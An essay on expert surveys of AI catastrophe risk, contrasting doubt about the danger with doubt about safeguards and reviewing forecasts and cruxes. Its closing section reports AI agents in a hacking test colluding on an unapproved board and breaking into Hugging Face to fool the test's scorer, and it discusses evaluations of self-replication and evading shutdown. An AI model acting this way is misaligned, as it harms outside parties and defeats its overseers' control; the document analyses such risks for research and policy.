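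### Catastrophe with and without new safeguards

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, nearly all with at least two years of professional work on AI risk, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

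The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each one within their expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause in the five years to September 2030. They did this once for business as usual, with no further AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

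A catastrophe in this study can be much smaller than an existential one. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy would each count, so someone who dismisses human extinction could still give a high figure.

The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five risks and the share of each probability that remains after mitigation. Dangerous capabilities had the highest probability. These are abilities, such as deception, hacking and weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or states racing each other release unsafe systems.

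| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 56% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 57% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 61% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 53% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 42% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Five stayed above 10 percent with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent. These figures can't simply be added, because the same catastrophe could count under several risks.

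The business-as-usual figure corresponds to P(hazard), though for a milder kind of catastrophe. The figure with mitigations corresponds to P(catastrophe). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the implied probability that the mitigations fail, which is 12 ÷ 21.5 ≈ 0.56 for dangerous capabilities and 7 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 0.42 for competitive dynamics. This assumes that the mitigations never cause a catastrophe themselves.

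On average, then, these experts accept that there is a danger and expect modest safeguards to remove about half of it. Neither doubting the danger nor doubting the safeguards describes their view well.

### What the mitigation figures leave open

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigation scenario short because they worried that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor answers to numbers whose practical meaning even experts would not know. They acknowledge that participants may therefore have imagined different policies. If one participant pictured voluntary testing and another compulsory licensing, their answers could differ even if they agreed about what works.

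The scenario also assumes that governments and companies make the effort, which many safeguard skeptics doubt. Suppose someone accepts the panel's figures for dangerous capabilities but thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that anyone will make that effort. Their probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 21.5, or about 17 percent, and the chance that safeguards fail rises from 56 to 78 percent. Some participants may already have allowed for half-hearted efforts. One, writing about discrimination by AI systems, warned that the measures might be "unevenly applied, insufficiently enforced, or circumvented by competitive pressures".

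This assumption matters most for competitive dynamics, which has the smallest remaining share in the table. Companies race because each expects the others not to hold back. Assuming that organisations and governments all make an effort removes part of that problem, so the drop to 7 percent is poor evidence that a race would be easy to stop.

The study also cannot establish why some risks fell further than others. Experts may have thought the mitigations would work better against those risks, or that people had already begun to implement them. A risk that starts higher also has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations. Measuring each fall as a share of its starting figure, instead of in percentage points, helps a little with the last explanation. Power centralisation started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by about 7 points instead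 of 10, the reverse of what a higher starting point alone would produce. But only 80 participants claimed expertise in power centralisation and 68 in competitive dynamics, and the confidence intervals for the two risks' starting figures overlap almost completely.

The written comments contain both kinds of doubt. On misalignment, two participants doubted the danger, one writing that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals and the other that any harm would come from human values imprinted on a model. Others doubted the safeguards, expecting pragmatic measures to reduce the risk only slightly or pointing out that nobody has a unified theory of how goals emerge in AI systems. A summary of the comments, written for the participants by an AI model, described skepticism about the mitigations as dominant. The average estimate for misalignment still fell by about half, perhaps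 because the people who wrote comments were more pessimistic than those who only gave numbers.

The list of risks mixes dangers with failures of safeguards. One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning laws and oversight that can't keep up with AI. An expert who rates it under business as usual is partly judging whether institutions will work, although the scenario is supposed to isolate the danger. The study also didn't ask which mitigations would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce, which Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation. They add that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate might call for a different response, such as a moratorium on developing the most advanced systems.

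### Important and hard, but no more urgent

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked a much larger group about alignment. Their 2,778 respondents had all published in one of six leading AI venues. They ran the survey in October 2023, so the answers predate three years of rapid progress.

Some respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would do exactly what people asked, even when they meant something else. They then judged how important this problem was, how valuable it was to work on today and how hard it was. Fifty-four percent called it at least very important, including 13 percent who put it among the most important problems in the field. Fifty-seven percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI, including 21 percent who thought it was much harder. But respondents did not generally think it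 was more valuable to work on than other problems.

The question about importance is close to a question about the danger, since failing to solve the alignment problem matters only if the failure would do harm. The question about difficulty concerns safeguards, but it only compares alignment with other AI problems. An expert could rate alignment as harder than all the others and still expect it to be solved.

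AI researchers have also misjudged how hard other problems are. In the same survey, they estimated that AI would have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, less than three years after the survey. Alignment might likewise turn out to be easier than researchers expected, or it might be harder relative to the problems they compared it with, if those were easier than they thought.

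Someone might call a problem important and hard but not want to work on it first because they expect slow progress. If alignment were twice as important as another problem but a year's work on it achieved half as much, the two would be equally valuable to work on. They might also think it is too early to make any progress, as Michael Littman did in 2015. Seventy percent of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so the answers don't suggest that they thought safety was getting too much attention. But Grace and colleagues defined that research broadly enough to include policy work and making algorithms easier to interpret.

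Grace and colleagues had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. Support for giving safety research more priority grew over the three surveys, though only slightly after 2022. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. But the median probability researchers gave to future AI advances causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 percent in both years.

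On another question, about the long-run effects of such machines, respondents even became less worried. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent.

In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cited, over half of the researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more, which suggests that concern has not faded. But like the earlier figures, this one reflects both how dangerous respondents thought AI was and what safeguards they expected.

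### Tools, agents and the off switch

Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree. The survey went to 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Around two-thirds were academics, and the rest included industry professionals and a small group of AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 interviews with AI experts. Several of the statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defines as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

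| Statement, shortened | Agree | Judgment it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | Hazard skepticism, about capability |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | Neither |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | Belief in the hazard, about capability |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Hazard skepticism, about motive |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | Hazard skepticism or safeguard confidence |
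| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Safeguard confidence |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | Belief in the hazard, about motive |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | The cost of safeguards |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | How much attention the risk deserves |

The answers formed two clusters. People with what Field calls the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that AIs will have no goals of their own, that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn a bad system off. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to be concerned. People in the first cluster doubt the danger and trust the safeguards, as Pinker and LeCun do in their arguments.

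The clusters matched respondents' preferences about when to build AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8.

None of the nine statements is about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe. Someone could reject the off-switch statement and still expect alignment to succeed, so rejecting it does not establish safeguard skepticism. The safety researchers rejected it almost unanimously, with an average of 1.29, yet most of them wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", which they probably would not want if they thought safety was impossible. Choosing the option "We should never build AGI" comes closest to indicating safeguard skepticism, but a person could choose it for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment.

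Many people also accept part of the case for danger but think that others exaggerate it. 43 percent called the risks overstated and 77 percent wanted researchers to be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent (43 + 77 − 100) agreed with both.

Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among respondents familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15 percent thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of other respondents.

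That is a large gap, but it comes from few people. About 23 percent of respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 percent represents three or four people. Safety researchers probably account for part of the gap. Their averages for the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. With seven raters, their average of 1.29 for the off-switch statement means that none of them agreed with it. If all seven were familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15 percent to a little over 20 percent.

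Elsewhere the link between familiarity and opinion is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People may also have learned the vocabulary because they were already worried. To test whether reading changes opinions, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk, but opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result does not support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

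### What other recent surveys ask

Surveys of AI experts have long focused on the danger. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, what risks it would bring and how fast it would develop. More recent surveys have added new groups and questions but still rarely cover whether safeguards would work.

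In the summer of 2024, University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent saw the two as about equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent gave priority to existential risks when answering an open question about what worried them most.

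The question asked for people's greatest worry, not for a probability, so the answers don't show that hazard skepticism is widespread. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might reasonably worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The 3 percent is therefore compatible with the 5 percent median that Grace and colleagues found.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Dozens saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans lose control of AI, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*. Loss of control requires both a system that could escape and safeguards that fail to hold it, so these answers combine judgments about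 the danger and the safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* separates how fast AI will progress from how dangerous that progress would be. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked its panel to forecast various harms, often under a given scenario for AI progress. By comparing these scenarios, it could partly isolate the risk that rapid progress would add. This helps with doubts about capability, because a forecaster who expects slow progress still has to estimate how dangerous fast progress would be. The report doesn't hold the danger constant and vary the safeguards, although the panel did forecast the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

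Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Someone who wants to stop presumably thinks there is some danger. But one person who wants to slow down may think safeguards would work with more time, while another may think they would never work, so a preference for slowing or stopping doesn't show what someone thinks of safeguards.

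### Who answers, and how the question is worded

People who agree to take a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it. The response rate was about 10 percent for Field and 15 percent for Grace and colleagues. Among the 826 experts whom Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through colleagues, it was 20 percent. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the subject and offered a $50 reward, and their checks found no sign of a large bias. Saeri and colleagues also let experts nominate themselves and rate only the risks they claimed to know about, so they warn that their panel may be unusually concerned. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, an extreme case of self-selection, gave a median of about 50 percent on an adapted version of Grace and colleagues' question.

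This kind of bias may distort estimates of the hazard more than estimates of the safeguards. If the Delphi panelists had doubled every probability because they were worried, the true figures for dangerous capabilities would be 10.75 percent and 6 percent, but the share of risk left after safeguards would still be 56 percent. That share would be wrong if the panel had also attracted people with unusually little faith in safeguards, or people whose jobs depend on believing that safeguards work.

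Wording can change answers too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the surveys by Grace and colleagues frame questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but their answers contain an inconsistency that bears on safeguards.

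One group in the 2023 survey estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Another group estimated the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4 percent. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Grace and colleagues assigned people to the questions at random and the 2022 survey produced the same pattern. Mentioning a failure of control probably made it easier to imagine. Asking about safeguards may therefore raise estimates of danger simply by bringing up the possibility that safeguards will fail.

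### Both judgments in the same person

None of these publications reports how individual experts combine the two judgments, so nobody can use them to count hazard skeptics and safeguard skeptics. In the 2023 survey, 54 percent called alignment important and 57 percent called it harder than other problems. The share who thought both could be as low as 11 percent (54 + 57 − 100) or as high as 54 percent. The respondents who see the danger could therefore be mostly different people from those who expect trouble with the safeguards, or they could all expect that trouble.

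The Delphi averages hide the same information. Two experts might both put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent under business as usual. If they agree that mitigations would reduce it to 12 percent, their averages match the published ones. The averages would be the same if the two held almost opposite views about safeguards, with one expecting mitigations to change nothing and the other expecting them to cut the risk to 2.5 percent, since (21.5 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 12.

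Saeri and colleagues compared each expert's answers for the two scenarios and found that expected severity fell consistently for all 24 risks. Most experts therefore probably thought mitigations would help at least a little. But the comparison doesn't show whether the experts who saw the greatest danger also had the least faith in safeguards. The researchers have made their data public, so someone may be able to work this out.

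Some researchers have proposed asking experts about safeguards more directly. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on which mitigations are effective and practical. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking experts in the United States and China what they think the risks are and which methods are most promising for each. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but also some unexpected agreement.

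Such a survey could ask each person for three probabilities: that a catastrophe happens if nobody adds safeguards, that it happens if governments and companies adopt the best safeguards the respondent considers feasible, and that they adopt those safeguards. Suppose one expert answers 60, 6 and 20 percent. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 60, or about 49 percent. Another answers 60, 50 and 90 percent, which gives 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60, or 51 percent. They would seem to agree in a survey that asked only for the overall probability. But the first thinks good safeguards are feasible and probably won't be adopted, while the second thinks the best feasible safeguards probably will be adopted and will reduce the risk only slightly.

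## Which findings would change each side's mind?

Surveys record what people believe about the danger and the safeguards, but rarely what would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI what would change theirs. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that they agree in advance should change their beliefs. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

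Eleven participants were skeptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of them were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The labels describe only a person's overall estimate, so a "skeptic" might doubt the hazard, trust the safeguards, or both.

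The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each joined a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes.

Neither side's estimates changed much. The median skeptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's went from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than before, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

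Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have.

The estimates also use a strict definition of existential catastrophe. A catastrophe short of extinction counted only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count, although many people would call it an existential catastrophe.

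### Waiting for different evidence

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers to seven questions. For comparison, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe at the start was 25 percent in the concerned group and 0.10 percent among the skeptics.

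| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
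| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.00% |
| Developers disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.00% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

A solution to alignment would almost end the concerned group's worry but leave the skeptics' median unchanged. News about lethal technology would raise the skeptics' median more than sevenfold and leave the concerned group's at 25 percent. Across the whole set of questions, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group's best cruxes mostly involved alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' involved lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power.

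This fits the division of p(doom) into a hazard and a chance that safeguards fail. The concerned participants already expected dangerous systems and wanted to know whether anyone could align them. The skeptics wanted to see an AI with the means or the motive to kill everyone. A promising alignment method therefore doesn't address the skeptics' doubt, which is about the hazard itself.

The skeptics' indifference to an alignment solution is still odd. If their 0.10 percent is a small hazard multiplied by some chance that safeguards fail, a working solution should reduce it to about 0.008 percent, the same proportional drop as in the concerned group's figure. They may have doubted that the solution would be real, since the concerned group would choose the panel judging it.

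Distrust affected other answers too. Each group's most valuable crux with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would follow alignment researchers, but the skeptics mostly would not. One skeptic, under the alias Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Participants probably saw a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trusted as a sign of good new evidence, not as something to copy.

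The groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both saw about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. The median skeptic saw a 30 percent chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance. But the concerned group expected that AI would displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the skeptics expected this in 2450.

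Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement about AI risk this century to four questions: how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the last question is about safeguards, while the first three match the doubts about capability, motive and impact that Pinker, LeCun and Marcus have raised in public.

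### How much a crux is worth

An event that would transform someone's view tells them little, on average, if they are almost certain it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore value a crux by how much a person should *expect* to learn from it. In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some finding. If the finding occurs, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two should average back to the starting point, and they do:

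0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 1.24 + 23.76 = 25

If the participant's possible later estimates averaged less than 25, the participant would already expect to become less worried and should lower the estimate now. One skeptic noticed the opposite problem in their own forecast. They thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded it was too low and multiplied it by ten.

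The same rule limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, because 0.10 × 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

To measure the size of a change from an old estimate p to a new estimate q, the researchers use

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

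This is how much q should outscore p as a forecast under a standard scoring rule if q is right. The value of a crux is the average of D over the two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, with logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0536 for the fall to 6.2 percent and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7 percent, so the crux has a value of 0.20 × 0.0536 + 0.80 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. For this person, knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.244. The crux is therefore about 5 percent as valuable as certainty, and at least half of the concerned participants had a crux about that good.

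Several popular questions were of no use to the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before deploying it. The mathematics question was little more useful, and its answer is already known, because AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely by 2030, but by their own forecasts it should barely change their views. The skeptics should now be at 0.12 percent instead of 0.10 percent, and the concerned group should be slightly less worried than if it hadn't happened.

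### The best shared crux

The crux most likely to bring the two groups together was a forecasting question about whether METR or a similar group would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

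Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, to whom they give the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Evaluators do not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. The researchers combine these estimates into 22.2 percent. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, only 1 point less than before. The reduction is 5.35 percent on the researchers' logarithmic measure of disagreement.

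If evaluators found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. Resolving the crux reduces their disagreement on average only because both expect evaluators not to find the abilities, which would make Yael a little less worried. This is discouraging for people who hope that a frightening test result will unite the two sides.

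One skeptic, James, gave three reasons for not being alarmed: the abilities might exist "only barely", a system could have them without harming anyone, and the discovery would prompt people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants would find the discovery reassuring because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time. The same announcement could therefore increase concern about the hazard and confidence in the safeguards. It would be better to ask separately what the system can do and whether anyone noticed before it could do damage.

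### Has the shared crux come true?

METR's published assessments do not yet show that any AI system meets the full definition, though some have come close to meeting parts of it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models anyone can download can already break into simple targets and copy themselves there, which goes a long way towards meeting the requirements on replication and resources.

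Evading deactivation is the main obstacle to a rogue deployment, in which a company's AI agents operate without its permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR concluded that these agents could not have kept a large rogue deployment running against "a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down".

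This test differs a little from the crux. An agent hiding on strangers' computers might never face such a determined opponent, so it could evade deactivation there even if it couldn't defeat its developer. The assessment also predates the summer's break-outs from test environments. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* warned that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

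The question stays open until December 31, 2030. The median skeptic gave a yes a 1 percent chance, which now looks much too low. But that skeptic also said that a yes would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 1 percent.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but people can check whether either side has been better at predicting the near future. The skeptics had come from a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review of the results, scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

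Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

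The other results don't show that the worried experts are the better guides. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

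The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The AI results do weaken one argument for hazard skepticism, that progress will be slow, but they have less bearing on whether AI will have dangerous goals or could kill everyone if it did.

Forecasters may since have learned to expect faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were right or fairly close on four AI benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Forecasters therefore did worst on the benchmark that matters most for the shared crux, since hacking is one of the abilities a system would need to copy itself and resist shutdown.

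### Why the two doubts need different tests

One clear example can refute the claim that something cannot happen. If a single AI system seizes computers that nobody told it to take, the claim that AI never seeks resources is false, however many other systems behave well.

A single working safeguard would also refute "No safeguard will ever work," but a safeguard against superintelligence works only if it holds every time a superintelligent system could do serious harm. No number of successes quite proves that it will, though one failure is enough to show that it doesn't. The successes also have to come at the level of capability in question.

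Most people aren't completely certain of their doubts, and for them the difference is one of degree. Suppose a hazard skeptic thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the danger is real, and a test then finds behaviour that is twenty times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds go from 2:98 to 40:98, so the estimate rises to 29 percent.

Suppose a safeguard skeptic is 90 percent sure that a method will fail against superintelligence, and the method then succeeds on a current model. Suppose also that it had a 95 percent chance of passing this easier test if it will work on superintelligence, and an 80 percent chance if it won't, because weaker systems are easier to control. The odds of failure go from 90:10 to 72:9.5, so the skeptic is still 88 percent sure. Ten such successes on stronger and stronger models would bring this down to 62 percent if the tests were independent.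 They wouldn't be independent if a system had learned to hide its bad tendencies.

A safeguard skeptic can reasonably remain unconvinced after seeing safeguards succeed many times. But if only a safely contained superintelligence would change their mind, they can't learn that they are wrong until somebody builds one. They can make their view testable sooner by predicting where current methods will begin to fail. For example, they might predict that supervision will fail once AI systems do research that people can't check, which could turn out to be false well before superintelligence.

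Hazard skeptics can also make their view untestable. An AI system that copies itself would refute the claim that AI lacks that capability, but a skeptic could then argue that AI has no motive to harm people, and after that, that killing everyone would be difficult. Nobody can demonstrate human extinction before it happens, so a skeptic who will accept no other evidence holds a view as hard to test as the claim that no safeguard could ever contain a superintelligence.

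### What each side should commit to in advance

People can avoid these retreats by writing down, before they know the result, what would change their minds. The commitments below follow from the two kinds of doubt, but opponents would have to negotiate the thresholds.

| View | Finding that should change it | Detail to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't become capable enough | AI completes long, unfamiliar projects in fields where a computer can't check the answer | Which fields, and how long the projects must be |
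| AI won't have a motive | A system pursues a harmful aim that nobody gave it, and does so repeatedly | How testers will rule out role-play and leading instructions |
| AI couldn't kill or permanently disempower humanity | Independent specialists in weapons and public health judge that AI could carry out every step of a plan to do so | Who the specialists are, and what resources the AI may use |
| Ordinary safeguards will be enough | A safeguard that a careful developer relied on fails against a system actively working around it | How serious the failure must be |
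| Safeguards won't work | A method keeps surviving determined attacks as systems grow more capable, past the point where the skeptic predicted failure | Where that point is, and who carries out the attacks |
| Companies won't use safeguards that work | Every leading developer accepts a costly delay and outsiders confirm it | How long the delay must be |

People who worry about the danger should also commit in advance to what would change their minds. If AI systems keep getting more capable and careful evaluators still find no harmful aims by an agreed date, the worried side's risk estimates should fall, as Yael's would from 22.9 percent to 19.4 percent.

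A commitment should also state a number for each outcome, and the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is, should equal the current estimate. People are poor at guessing these numbers quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe in that case was 37 percent when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17 percent, below their starting estimate, when they spent about an hour.

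The two sides also need a judge they both trust. Otherwise the losing side can dismiss the result, as the skeptics seemed ready to dismiss an alignment solution approved by their opponents' panel. For a question about AI regulation, Rosenberg and colleagues planned to settle ambiguities with a panel of experienced forecasters, half recommended by the skeptics and half by the concerned group.

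## What have AI systems and safeguards shown so far?

In 2023, the participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project had to imagine an AI system attacking a real company without being told to. In 2026, AI systems did this several times. Developers and outside testers have also begun to measure how often particular safeguards work, so there is now some evidence for judging both kinds of doubt.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

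On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given one of these started looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 11 they got into its servers and began moving through its systems.

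Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, but OpenAI has said that agents went on compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. METR's investigation doesn't establish how much damage the agents did, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise.

METR concluded that the agents broke into another company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them legitimately, and they were looking for a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined it because they thought it would help the other agents.

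At least for hacking, this is strong evidence against the view that AI is too weak to be dangerous any time soon. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched the group's results, even if it ran for a long time. But the group never achieved its main goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

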